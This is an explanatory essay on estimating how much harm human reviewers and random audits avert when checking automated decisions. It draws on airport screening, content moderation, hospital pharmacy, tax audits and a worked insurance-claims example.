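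The order of the queue also matters. By Turan's formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who saw all 83 dangerous actions first would miss about 37% of them, even if every safe action were queued behind them. That is fewer than the reviewer would miss at the best escalation rate in the simulation. No real guard could sort the actions perfectly, but putting the riskiest first would reduce the misses caused by fatigue without anyone choosing an exact cut-off.

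Studies of people at work give a more mixed picture. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) followed 41 airport screeners for four months, randomly assigning them to normal sessions of about 20 minutes or sessions of up to an hour. In the longer sessions, the share of projected threats that screeners caught held steady when the workload was low or average, but fell over time when it was high, as screeners sped up. Screeners in these sessions could stop early if they felt tired, and they averaged about 35 minutes, so the study does not show what would happen if everyone had to work the full hour.

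The same paper describes an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez with a similar pattern. When screeners had more than 5.4 images a minute to inspect, they caught 94% of projected threats at first and 87% after 30 minutes. At a slower pace, their catch rate was stable. Even at high workload, the catch rate fell much more gradually than Turan's curve, which drops from 100% to 20% in 40 reviews.

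Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no fall in the share of cancers caught as experts read up to 200 women's mammograms without a long break. The share of women the experts called back for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because there were fewer false alarms, and the average time per case fell from about 74 seconds to 55. Because they caught the same share of cancers with fewer false alarms and in less time, these experts would have averted more harm per hour late in a session than at the start. But they worked at their own pace and chose their own breaks.

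Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied nurses who assess callers to a Swedish medical advice line. They registered their hypotheses and tests in advance because many earlier studies had left researchers free to choose the analysis that seemed to show fatigue. Nurses who had worked longer were no more likely to fall back on their usual urgency rating and did not give higher ratings. In every main test, the data favoured no effect by more than 22 to 1. The study did not measure whether the ratings were correct.

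None of these professionals had a job much like approving an AI agent's actions, where requests can arrive by the hundred and interrupt other work. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid the prompts. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often users do this. But a user who has switched off the prompts catches no errors, even if that person would have read a single request carefully.

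The insurer's hybrid policy gives each reviewer two long claims an hour, while the uncertainty-based policy gives them 15 short ones. The evidence from airports suggests that fatigue is more likely under the uncertainty-based policy, but insurance claims are very different from X-ray images. The insurer could test for fatigue by randomly assigning reviewers to lighter and heavier days, with the same mix of claims and a few seeded errors in each. If the catch rate fell on the heavier days, the insurer should use the lower rate to forecast the results of any policy that would keep reviewers that busy.

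## How much harm does a corrected error prevent?

A corrected error prevents only the harm that was still to come and that nothing else would have stopped. Suppose a post that breaks a platform's rules would get 10,000 views if it stayed up, and a reviewer removes it after 7,000. That leaves 3,000 views to prevent. If user reports would soon have led to its removal and prevented 1,000 of those views anyway, the reviewer prevents 2,000. In general:

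harm averted by a correction = harm of the error × (1 − share already done) × (1 − share of the rest that something else would have stopped)

The *h* in the value of a review should be this smaller amount. The harm of a wrong overturn, *h*′, can shrink in the same way, because a legitimate post that is wrongly removed loses fewer views if most of its audience has already seen it.

If an insurer wrongly refuses to cover an operation and a reviewer reverses the refusal three weeks later, the patient gets the operation but has already spent three weeks in pain.

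### How much of a post's audience does removal cut off?

In *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) propose a measure called prevented dissemination. They predict the engagement (such as likes, shares and comments) a post would have received if it had stayed up, and count the part that its removal prevented. In their study of public Facebook posts, removals prevented only 24–30% of the predicted engagement.

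*Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research*, from Northeastern University, describes a study of 2.6 million posts from 17,504 news and entertainment pages in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The researchers checked English pages every six hours and the others every two hours, from mid-June to the start of August 2023. About 16,000 posts disappeared, mostly various kinds of spam. The median post got half of its engagement within three hours, so even a same-day removal came late. Among English posts, the top 1% received 58% of the engagement.

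Several of the same researchers had developed the approach in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023). The study examined posts from 2,551 US news sources around the time of the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. For each page, they calculated how engagement with an average surviving post grew over time. If a post was last seen 21 hours after publication, they counted the engagement that the page's average post receives after 21 hours as prevented. They used separate averages for viral posts, defined as those with at least 14,600 engagements.

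To test the method, the researchers pretended to remove 10,000 posts that had survived and compared the predictions with what happened. Predictions were about 90% accurate for ordinary posts and 84% for viral ones. Many of the errors cancelled out, so the predicted totals were within 3.2% and 4.5% of the true ones, respectively. The test therefore supports using the method to estimate totals, as the researchers did, more than using it to decide which individual post to review. Because the test used only posts that survived, it also can't show whether posts that break the rules attract more engagement than other posts on the same page.

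In the three-week baseline period before the riot, half of the removed posts were last seen within 21 hours of publication. Removals prevented 21.2% of predicted engagement. Only 61 of the 3,843 removed posts were viral, but they had received 45% of the engagement. Removing a viral post prevented 7,289 engagements on average, compared with 151 for an ordinary post. If both take equally long to review, an hour spent on viral posts prevents about 48 times as much engagement.

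From 12 January, Facebook seems to have applied new rules to older posts. Removing the 1,075 posts taken down more than 30 hours after publication in this period prevented only 0.6% of their predicted engagement. A platform that counted removals would give its reviewers as much credit for these as for any others.

These percentages describe posts that stayed up long enough for researchers to find them. Goldstein and colleagues' data came from daily checks, which missed many posts that disappeared within hours. Neither study could observe posts that Facebook blocked before publication. Moderation as a whole may therefore prevent a much larger share of harmful engagement. But a post could stay up for up to a day after its last daily check, so the 21.2% is probably too high for the posts it covers.

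*Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulates how illegal posts spread through a network of followers, including when posts are removed quickly. When removal took a day on average, it reduced views of illegal posts by about 60%. With average delays below nine hours, the reduction was at least about 95%. But the paper also cites an earlier model in which removal after only four hours reduced the number of such posts by just 56%. Speed matters a great deal in both models, but neither establishes how much harm a platform would prevent by removing posts an hour sooner.

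### From engagement to harm

Engagement is only a rough measure of how many people see a post. CrowdTangle, the Facebook tool that Goldstein and colleagues used, did not show views. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) also used reactions as a proxy for visibility, after checking them against views.

Views also don't measure harm, because the harm a view does depends on the content. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children told Goldstein and colleagues that it takes down its posts about missing children once the children are found. The dataset contained 185 such posts with 344,000 engagements. Removing them prevented no harm, and removing them earlier might have caused a lot. Less extreme differences matter too, since a view of a clickbait headline usually does much less damage than a view of a terrorist's recruitment video.

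One solution is to multiply views by a severity weight. If a platform gives clickbait a weight of 1 and a threat a weight of 1,000, preventing 500 views of the threat counts five times as much as preventing 100,000 views of the clickbait. These weights are invented, and a real platform would have to justify the weights it chose.

The choice of what to count can reverse a conclusion before anyone assigns weights. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, outside researchers found more hateful posts, while Musk claimed that people were seeing fewer of them. Tech Policy Press' *What Are the Politics of a Platform* points out that both may be right, because a platform can show hateful posts to fewer people without removing them. Truong and colleagues distinguish impressions, the number of times people see illegal content, from reach, the number of different people who see any. If one person sees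 ten threats, that counts as ten impressions but a reach of one.

People may also find similar content elsewhere. CIDRAP's *Facebook's policy on anti-COVID vaccine content didn't stop users from finding it* describes a study of more than 200,000 Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines, which found that removing some of the misinformation did not reduce engagement with such content. In a related simulation, *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) found that adding moderators helped at first, but the effect faded as demand recovered. If half of the people who would have seen a removed post see an equally harmful one instead, the removal averts only half as much harm as the prevented engagement suggests.

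### Pricing a prescribing error

Hospital pharmacists review doctors' prescriptions and suggest changes, and researchers have estimated how much harm this prevents. A corrected prescription leaves no injury to count, so someone has to judge how likely the original was to hurt the patient.

*Cost-outcome description of clinical pharmacist interventions in a university teaching hospital* (Gallagher, Byrne and colleagues, 2014) did this for 4,257 interventions at a hospital in Cork, Ireland. It used a method by Nesbit and colleagues that converts each judgement into one of five probabilities of an "adverse drug event" (harm to a patient from medication).

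| Judged chance of harm | Weight | Interventions | Expected adverse events prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.6 | 119 | 71 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 1,101 | 440 |
| Low | 0.1 | 1,514 | 151 |
| Very low | 0.01 | 683 | 7 |
| None | 0 | 840 | 0 |

In total, the pharmacists prevented about 670 adverse events. Treating one costs an estimated €1,057, so they saved €708,221. Gallagher and colleagues assumed that each intervention takes 22.5 minutes, which gives about 1,600 hours of work and €444 of harm averted per reviewer hour.

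That figure is probably much too high. Doctors had the final say, and the records show that they accepted 30% of the suggestions and rejected 1%, with no outcome recorded for the other 69%. Counting only the known acceptances reduces the figure to about €133 an hour. The hours are also in doubt, because the equivalent of 13.8 full-time pharmacists recorded these interventions, but 1,600 hours is only about one person's working year. Reviewer hours should also include the time pharmacists spend reading prescriptions that need no change.

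The weights are subjective. The lead researcher scored every intervention, and two academic pharmacists checked a sample of 100. Their average agreement was 0.744, which the researchers considered acceptable. Training can raise agreement. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, pharmacists who had discussed their differences reached an agreement of at least 0.76 on severity, where 1 is perfect, and they agreed perfectly a year later. But agreement among people trained on the same rules doesn't show that a "medium" error would harm 40% of patients.

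In the systematic review *What is the evidence that a pharmacy team working in an acute or emergency medicine department improves outcomes for patients*, only two of the studies that rated severity used a separate group of staff as raters. Independent raters would at least have less reason to exaggerate the value of the pharmacists' work. The studies also used different scales, so their results are hard to compare.

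Gallagher and colleagues tested how much their assumptions mattered. Raising every probability by half increased the ratio of benefits to costs from 8.6 to about 13, and lowering every probability by half reduced it to about 4. Using other published costs for an adverse event raised it as high as 49. These tests help in deciding whether to employ pharmacists at all. But multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which reviews are the most valuable, so a hospital choosing what to review should vary the weights relative to each other. For example, if pharmacists could correct either ten "low" errors or three "medium" ones in the same time, the medium errors would be the better choice only if each did more than 3.3 times as much harm as a low one. Under Nesbit's weights, each does 4 times as much.

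### Choosing a unit

Measuring harm in money lets an organisation compare it directly with wages. But the €1,057 is a hospital's average cost, so a brief rash and a fatal bleed count the same, and the patient's suffering is left out. *Clinical pharmacists’ interventions for preventing adverse events in critically ill neonates*, a study from Qatar, values each adverse event at the cost of two extra days in the same unit, so the same injury counts for more where beds are more expensive.

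| Unit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Easy to add up and compare with wages | Leaves out harms that nobody pays for |
| Injuries | Counts what happens to people | Treats minor and severe injuries alike unless someone weights them |
| Severity-weighted exposure | Suits harm that spreads through many views | Depends on the chosen weights, and many views do no harm |
| Expert severity score | Can cover harms that have no price | A score of 8 may not be twice as bad as a 4 |

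Expert scores are useful when nobody knows the outcome of a mistake. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* had five clinicians independently score each error from 0 to 10 and took the average, treating scores below 3 as minor and above 7 as severe. This is a sensible way to group errors, but dividing the total score by reviewer hours would be harder to justify, because it assumes that preventing four errors scored 2 is as good as preventing one scored 8. The hospital could ask the clinicians how many minor errors they would accept to prevent one severe error.

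Severity and probability also need separate estimates. *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews* matched the categories of a standard severity scale to Nesbit's probabilities. This can assign the wrong probability to an error that could be fatal but almost never is, or to one that causes mild nausea in most patients.

### Harms that resist a single scale

Some harms are so different that any choice of how to weigh them against each other seems arbitrary. *A new approach on assessing clinical pharmacists’ impact on prescribing errors* called an error potentially severe if it might have raised the risk of death, damaged an organ, prolonged the hospital stay or increased costs by more than €100 a day. Counting these errors would give an expensive prescription the same weight as a risk of death.

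Content moderation can harm public debate as well as individual users. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz studied 5 million US political tweets and found that removing the toxic ones changed the overall content about as much as removing 4 of 67 topics at random. A platform can estimate both this change and the number of toxic tweets that users no longer see, but it still has to judge how much change to the debate is acceptable for a given reduction in toxic tweets.

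An organisation can often compare policies without answering that question. Suppose policy A prevents 50,000 harmful views a day and wrongly removes 20 posts, while policy B prevents 40,000 and wrongly removes 30. Policy A is better on both counts, however the two harms are weighted. If policy B wrongly removed only 10 posts, the choice would depend on whether 10 fewer wrongful removals are worth 10,000 more harmful views. Policy A would be better for anyone who thinks a wrongful removal is less bad than 1,000 harmful views, so someone who equates a removal with 50 views would choose the same policy as someone who equates it with 500.

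Some people reject even this kind of comparison because they believe that no number of minor harms can outweigh a death. They could require the team to review every potentially fatal case first and use harm averted per hour to allocate the remaining time. If both policies meet that requirement, people who disagree about the value of a life can still compare how much harm the policies avert in the remaining cases.

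### Break-even ratios

The second insurer's figures assume that a mistake on a large claim does 100 times as much harm as one on a small claim, because $1,000 is 100 times $10. A patient who spends an afternoon on the phone over either claim might disagree. Let *R* be the ratio between the two harms, and measure everything in multiples of the harm from one small mistake. An hour of review then averts:

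- 2 × 0.095 × *R* = 0.19 × *R* if the team reviews large and uncertain claims first
- about 0.108 × *R* if it reviews all large claims in order of arrival
- 15 × 0.175 = 2.625 if it reviews borderline claims first

Reviewing large, uncertain claims is better than reviewing borderline ones if 0.19 × *R* exceeds 2.625, that is, if *R* exceeds about 14. Reviewing all large claims in order of arrival is better than reviewing borderline ones only if *R* exceeds about 24.

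| Harm ratio | Large and uncertain first | All large claims | Borderline first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | **2.6** |
| 20 to 1 | **3.8** | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 30 to 1 | **5.7** | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 100 to 1 | **19** | 10.8 | 2.6 |

Managers who believe the ratio is 30, 100 or 1,000 therefore rank the three policies in the same order. A manager who believes it is 20 would swap the second and third policies but still choose the same one. At 10 to 1, the policy of reviewing borderline claims ranks first, and a hybrid policy that used this ratio to calculate *v* would also review those claims first.

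The break-even ratios also show which objections matter. If every mistake costs an extra $40 in phone calls and paperwork, the ratio falls to $1,040 to $50, or about 21 to 1. Reviewing large and uncertain claims is still the best choice, but reviewing all large claims is now worse than reviewing borderline ones. Reviewing borderline claims would become the best choice only if the extra cost exceeded about $67 per mistake.

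Later corrections could matter more. If appeals would undo 80% of the harm from mistakes on large claims but none on small ones, the ratio of preventable harm would be 20 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. Borderline claims would come first if appeals undid more than about 86% of the harm on large claims. This assumes that appeals undo reviewers' own mistakes on large claims just as often.

The break-even ratios also depend on the other estimates. If anchoring cut the catch rate on large and uncertain claims from 50% to 25%, the ratio needed to justify reviewing them first would rise from 14 to about 40. Agreement that a large mistake is at least 20 times as bad would then no longer be enough to decide which claims to review first, and the insurer would need a better estimate of the catch rate.

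When people's estimates of the ratio fall on both sides of the break-even point, they can compare how much harm the team would fail to avert if it chose the wrong order of review. If the ratio is 10 to 1 and the team reviews large and uncertain claims first, it averts 72% of the harm it could have averted by starting with borderline claims. If the ratio is 100 to 1 and the team reviews borderline claims first, it averts 14% of the harm it could have averted by starting with large and uncertain claims. A manager who thinks the two ratios are equally likely has good reason to start with the large and uncertain claims.

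## How can harm be estimated in cases nobody reviewed?

An organisation can estimate the harm in unreviewed cases by checking a random sample of them. Ordinary review records can't supply this estimate, because the escalation policy determined which cases reviewers saw.

The second insurer's hybrid policy leaves 9,960 of the day's 10,000 claims unreviewed. The system gets 413 of these wrong, including 33 large ones. These mistakes do $36,800 of harm, which is 79% of the harm the system would do without any review. A real insurer would not know these figures. It could use the 40 claims its team reviewed to estimate how much harm the hybrid policy averts, but it could not tell from them whether a different policy would avert more.

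### Selective labels

When outcome data exist only for the cases someone chose to examine, researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with coining the term in 2017. D'Amour encountered the problem while advising a company that made very small loans. Loan officers decided who could borrow, and the company recorded whether borrowers repaid. If an AI system would have refused a loan that an officer approved, the company could check which of them was right. But if an officer refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

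Much of the early research concerns bail. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases that person, and the judge may have noticed things in the courtroom that no database contains. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains how Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues got around this by using cases where judges disagree. If a court assigns defendants to judges more or less at random, a lenient judge will release some people whom a strict judge would have jailed. How those defendants behave after release is evidence about the people the strict judge did jail.

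Disagreement among judges provides no evidence about defendants whom every judge would jail. For such cases, the 2018 paper suggests using the experts' shared decision in place of the missing outcome, provided there is reason to think they agree because of their expertise. If they all make the same mistake, this method would copy it.

An escalation policy can hide the system's errors in the same way. Suppose hospitals start using a new implant, and the insurer's system refuses the claims with high confidence because it misclassifies them as cosmetic surgery. The hybrid policy never escalates these claims, so reviewers never correct one. In the insurer's records, a type of claim that the system always gets wrong then looks the same as a type that it always gets right. If the insurer retrains the system on reviewed claims, the training data will contain no evidence that these refusals were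 wrong.

### Random audits

To estimate harm from a random audit, an organisation has to know each case's chance of selection, *π*. If *h* is the harm of the decision, counted as zero when the decision was right, then:

estimated harm = sum of *h* / *π* over the audited cases

This is inverse-probability weighting, which Choe and colleagues applied to a classifier's visible answers. The estimate is right on average because each case enters the sum with probability *π* and adds *h* / *π* when it does, so its expected contribution is *π* × *h* / *π* = *h*. The probabilities can differ between cases as long as none is zero. The insurer's ordinary reviews don't meet this condition because the hybrid policy never selects a large claim that the system is confident about.

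Suppose the insurer audits 80 of the 960 large unreviewed claims and 40 of the 9,000 small ones, which takes about 12 hours. Each large claim then stands for 12 claims and each small one for 225. If the auditors find three wrong large claims and two wrong small ones, the estimate is:

3 × $1,000 × 12 + 2 × $10 × 225 = $40,500

The true figure is $36,800. Adding up the harm without the weights would give $3,020.

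### What tax auditors miss

The IRS runs a large programme of this kind, the National Research Program. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) used its line-by-line audits of 71,900 tax returns from 2010 to 2014. The IRS stratified the sample by dividing taxpayers into groups and drawing at random from each. Sampling weights make the results represent the whole population.

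The IRS also did 791,900 ordinary audits in 2014 alone, but it chose those returns because it suspected a problem. Such returns are more likely than random ones to need a large correction, so an estimate based on them would exaggerate how much tax people fail to report. In the random audits, Black and colleagues found that the share of returns understating tax by at least $200 rose with income, and that the average correction was largest among the top tenth of earners.

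The true figures for high earners are probably even higher, because earlier research cited by Black and colleagues found that the programme under-detects their tax evasion. Weighting corrects for which returns the IRS selected, but it can't correct for income that auditors fail to find, perhaps because it is in a foreign account. If auditors find only half of the evasion in a group, a larger sample will give a more precise estimate of that half but will still miss the rest.

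The insurer's auditors could also make mistakes. If they were exactly as accurate as its reviewers and checked all 960 large unreviewed claims, they would find about 22 of the 33 wrong decisions and label about 11 right decisions as wrong. Their total of 33 would be correct only by luck. A third of the decisions on their list would be right, so if the insurer used the list to improve its system, it would teach the system some of the auditors' errors.

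### Sampling views instead of posts

Meta audits what its moderation misses by measuring prevalence, the estimated percentage of views that were of content that breaks its rules. According to Meta's *prevalence metric*, staff label the content in a sample of Facebook or Instagram views. If 20 in 10,000 sampled views show forbidden nudity, the prevalence of nudity is 0.2%.

A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one view. This is useful if harm is proportional to views, because the sample then concentrates on the posts that do the most harm. Each sampled view also gets the same weight, because a popular post's higher chance of selection cancels out its greater harm.

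Prevalence is close to what this reference calls residual harm. Facebook lists four reasons why people see forbidden content. The platform may detect a post only after people have seen it, take time to review it, wrongly leave it up or never detect it. Prevalence covers all four, but doesn't show how much each contributes. The "proactive rate" covers much less. It is the share of removed content that the platform found before users reported it. This rate was over 97% for hate speech in 2021, but Facebook (2021) acknowledged that it doesn't measure what the company missed.

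When Meta introduced its prevalence measure, Schultz, then its head of analytics, defined the total impact of bad content in *Hard Questions* as its views multiplied by the impact of each view. Schultz wrote that Meta could rank kinds of harm by priority but couldn't compare their severity in numbers. Meta therefore reports prevalence separately for each type of violation, and the figures can't be added to give the total harm.

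Meta still publishes prevalence, but only twice a year since the start of 2026. It changed the schedule to match its reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). In the latest figures, from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to real-world events.

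The figures can also change when the labelling changes. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta said this apparent increase came from better reviewer training and new review procedures. It also said its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. Meta credits large language models with the fall in nudity on Facebook in 2026. If similar models now help label the sample, the measured prevalence would not reflect any mistakes they share with the enforcement software. Relabelling a fixed set of old samples with each new method would show how much of a change comes from the labelling.

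Prevalence also leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram. The areas it covers account for more than 90% of views, but some kinds of harm, such as grooming, may be concentrated in the rest.

### When serious mistakes are rare

Suppose the insurer spends about 12 hours auditing 200 of its 9,960 unreviewed claims, giving each the same chance of selection. Only 33 of the 9,960 are both large and wrong, so the audit has a 51% chance of finding none of them, even if the auditors never make a mistake.

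Audits could find no large, wrong claims even if there were many. If a share *s* of claims is large and wrong, the chance of finding none in *n* audits is (1 − *s*)ⁿ, or about *e*^(−*ns*). This falls to 5% when *ns* is about 3, so finding none rules out only shares above about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 200 audits the limit is 1.5%, or about 149 claims, so the insurer could be losing $149,000 a day even if the audits found none.

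The audit has a 35% chance of finding exactly one large mistake. That claim would represent about 50 claims, so the insurer would estimate the harm from large mistakes at $49,800. Its estimate will be either zero or at least $49,800, so it can't be close to the true figure of $33,000.

The insurer would do much better to spend the same hours on large claims. These take 7.5 minutes each on average, so the auditors could check 94 of the 960. They would expect to find about three mistakes, and the chance of finding none would fall to about 3%. If they found none, the limit would be about 31 claims instead of 149.

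| | 200 claims of any size | 94 large claims |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 12 hours | About 12 hours |
| Expected number of large mistakes found | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| Chance of finding none | 51% | 3% |
| Upper limit if the audit finds none | About 149 | About 31 |
| Claims that each large mistake stands for | About 50 | About 10 |

Even the better audit gives only a rough estimate. If it found three mistakes, the true number could be from about 6 to 87. It would also take twelve hours, more than half of the team's day, so the insurer would probably spread the work over a longer period. Working two hours a day for 30 days, the auditors could check 480 large claims and estimate the average daily number of large mistakes as 33, give or take 16.

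Choe and colleagues made their estimates more precise by adding a model's predictions, and *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) does the same for selective labels. The insurer could predict the harm in every unreviewed claim, add up the predictions, and use the audit to estimate how far off the total is. But this adds little precision when mistakes are rare. A well-calibrated model would predict $20 of harm for every large claim with a 2% chance of a $1,000 error, and the audit's estimate would still depend on whether its sample included one of the few claims with such an error.

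Meta has the same problem with content that people rarely see. For some violations, it finds too few cases to estimate prevalence, so it gives only an upper limit. Its example is 0.04% for terrorist propaganda. A simple random sample of 7,500 views with no violations would give that limit. That sample could come from a platform with almost no propaganda or from one where 3 in every 10,000 views are of propaganda.

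### When the stakes are misjudged

Auditing only large claims gives the insurer no information about the small ones, however long the audit runs. Usually this matters little, because the 380 wrong decisions among them do only $3,800 of harm. But suppose 20 of those decisions refuse $10 packs of test strips to people with diabetes, who then can't control their blood sugar and end up in hospital. If each refusal really does $1,000 of harm, the insurer is missing about $20,000 of harm a day.

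The insurer can avoid this by giving every claim some chance of selection. The earlier audit of 80 large claims and 40 small ones does so, though it raises the chance of finding no large mistakes from about 3% to 5%. With this design, misjudging the stakes makes the estimate less precise but still right on average.

The loss of precision can be severe. On any one day, the audit has only about a 9% chance of selecting one of the 20 refusals, and when it does, that refusal stands for 225 claims and adds $225,000 to the estimate. The insurer would have to spend around 207 hours checking about 4,000 small claims to find nine such refusals. Discarding the $225,000 results as outliers would make the average too low.

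Auditors also have to judge the harm for themselves. If they copy the $10 from the claim form, they will record a small mistake even when they find one of these refusals.

A standard rule for dividing audit time makes each group's chance of selection proportional to the spread of harm within the group divided by the square root of the time an audit takes. Under this rule, the insurer should be about 100 times as likely to select a large claim that the system is confident about as a routine one. The insurer estimates the spread from its own beliefs about stakes and error rates, which may be wrong, so it should also set a minimum chance of selection for every group.

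View counts can also be a poor measure of the stakes. In September 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported that Meta had run more than 300 ads containing suspected child sexual abuse material, most of it made with AI. The ads reached more than 29,000 people, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026). Meta's services have billions of users, so a sample of views would be very unlikely to include one of these ads. Investigators can find such cases by searching for a specific harm, but a search can't show how common they are.

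### Complaints, appeals and late outcomes

Some mistakes are discovered without an audit because a customer complains or the consequences become obvious. This evidence takes little effort to collect and is sometimes more reliable than an auditor's opinion, but each kind leaves out certain people and mistakes.

| Evidence | Mistakes it can reveal | Mistakes it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals to an insurer | Wrong refusals | Wrong payments, and refusals of people who are too ill or discouraged to appeal |
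| Reports from social media users | Posts that offend someone who sees them | Posts that only sympathetic people see |
| Chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a disputed card payment | Fraud that the system let through | Honest payments that the system blocked, and fraud that the cardholder doesn't notice |
| Loan repayments | Loans to people who default | Refusals of people who would have repaid |
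| Cancers found between screenings | Missed cancers that soon cause symptoms | Missed cancers that grow slowly, and women who move away |

Suppose 20 of the insurer's 33 large mistakes are wrong refusals and 13 are wrong payments. If a quarter of the wrongly refused patients appeal and win, the insurer will learn of five mistakes. It could multiply by four to estimate the number of wrong refusals, but only if it knew that fraction. It would still learn nothing about the wrong payments, since neither the patient nor the hospital has a reason to complain.

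The insurer can estimate what share of wrong refusals patients appeal by auditing a random sample of refused claims after the deadline for appeals. It can then use appeals as a daily indicator of wrong refusals between audits. However, these audits come too late to spare patients the delay.

The number of complaints can also change when the number of mistakes doesn't. Meta has made it easier for people in the EU to flag illegal content (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta streamlines reporting options for EU users*). Reports could increase as a result even if the amount of illegal content stays the same.

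Someone also has to check each complaint. The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, reported to Instagram 253 accounts and posts that it considered hateful or extremist. According to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026), Instagram removed 19 of them and said it lacked the capacity to review another 20. A count of successful complaints would record 19 violations, while the group would count 253. Neither number shows how many of the items broke Instagram's rules, and Instagram reached no verdict on the 20 it said it couldn't review.

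Outside counts may measure something different from the platform's own figures. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. In its report for the first half of 2026, Meta describes prevalence as steady for most types of violation. Both could be right, as in the dispute over hateful posts on Twitter, because the group counted comments and Meta estimates views. They may also disagree about which comments are hateful.

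Late evidence makes recent policies look better than old ones. If an insurer adopts a new policy in June and compares it with the old one in July, most of the appeals against June's decisions will not have arrived yet. It should count only the appeals that arrive within the same number of days after a decision under each policy. Breast screening needs a much longer wait. The English study described earlier followed women for three years to find the cancers that experts had missed.

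### Elusion tests

Lawyers do a similar audit when they search for evidence. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions, and software often discards most of the collection before a person reads any of it. To check the discarded documents, lawyers can read a random sample of them. The share of the sample that turns out to be relevant is called the elusion rate.

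Suppose the software discards 900,000 documents, and lawyers find 15 relevant ones in a sample of 3,000. The elusion rate is 0.5%, which suggests that the software missed about 4,500 relevant documents. If the search had found 40,500 others, it would have found 90% of the relevant documents, but if it had found only 4,500, it would have found half, with the same elusion rate. A low elusion rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a search was thorough when relevant documents are rare.

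The elusion rate, like accuracy, counts every error equally, even when some matter more than others. The insurer's hybrid policy leaves errors in 4.1% of unreviewed claims, compared with 3.4% for the uncertainty-based policy, but those errors do less harm in total ($36,800 compared with $45,900). An insurer that borrowed the test should report the harm in the unreviewed claims as well as the number of errors.

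### Bounds when there has been no audit

An organisation that has never done a random audit can still calculate the least and the most harm that unreviewed cases could have caused. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that does this for AI systems, and loans are a convenient example.

Suppose loan officers have decided 1,000 applications, and an AI system disagrees with 110 of their decisions. It would refuse 50 people whom the officers approved. Of these, 20 defaulted and 30 repaid, so the system would avoid 20 mistakes and make 30 new ones, a net increase of 10. It would also approve 60 people whom the officers refused, and nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Overall, the system would make 70 more mistakes than the officers if all 60 would have defaulted, and 50 fewer if all 60 would have repaid.

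The gap between the two limits is 120 mistakes, or twice the number of people whose outcomes are unknown. More generally, if wrongly refusing a loan costs *ℓ* times as much as wrongly approving one, the gap per application is:

(1 + *ℓ*) × share of applicants whom the officers refused and the system would approve

A randomised trial can reduce the number of unknown outcomes. Suppose a lender randomly assigns applicants to a strict office or a lenient one, and the AI system would approve 700 of every 1,000 applicants at either. The strict office approves 600 of those 700, of whom 580 repay and 20 default, so 100 outcomes are unknown. The lenient office approves 620, of whom 550 repay and 70 default, so 80 are unknown. Because random assignment makes the two groups alike, at least 580 of the 700 would repay and at least 70 would default, which leaves only 50 unknown.

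Without further assumptions, the insurer's bounds would be almost useless, because harm could range from zero if every unreviewed decision were right to $1,050,000 a day if every one were wrong. If the insurer assumes that the error rate for unreviewed large claims is no higher than the 25% found in reviewed ones, the upper bound on harm from large claims falls from $960,000 a day to $240,000. The assumption may be reasonable, but it fails for novel cases where the system is confidently wrong, such as the new implants.

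Researchers can get a single estimate by making stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that the recorded data account for how people chose which cases to examine, and that every kind of case had some chance of being examined. If those choices also depended on unrecorded information, the paper's method can give only a range, and only for certain ways of counting losses. A random audit that can select any case satisfies both assumptions by design.

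### Are audits worth the time?

A manager could object that audits waste reviewers' time on cases that rarely need correcting. Even if auditors correct the mistakes they find, an hour spent auditing large and confident claims averts $62 of harm, compared with $190 for an hour of the hybrid policy's reviews.

But the insurer's case for the hybrid policy depends on its belief that the system gets only 2% of large claims wrong when it is confident. If the true rate were above about 3.6%, an hour spent on those claims would avert more than $190, and the team should review them first. The hybrid policy's reviews can't show whether the rate is that high because they never include those claims.

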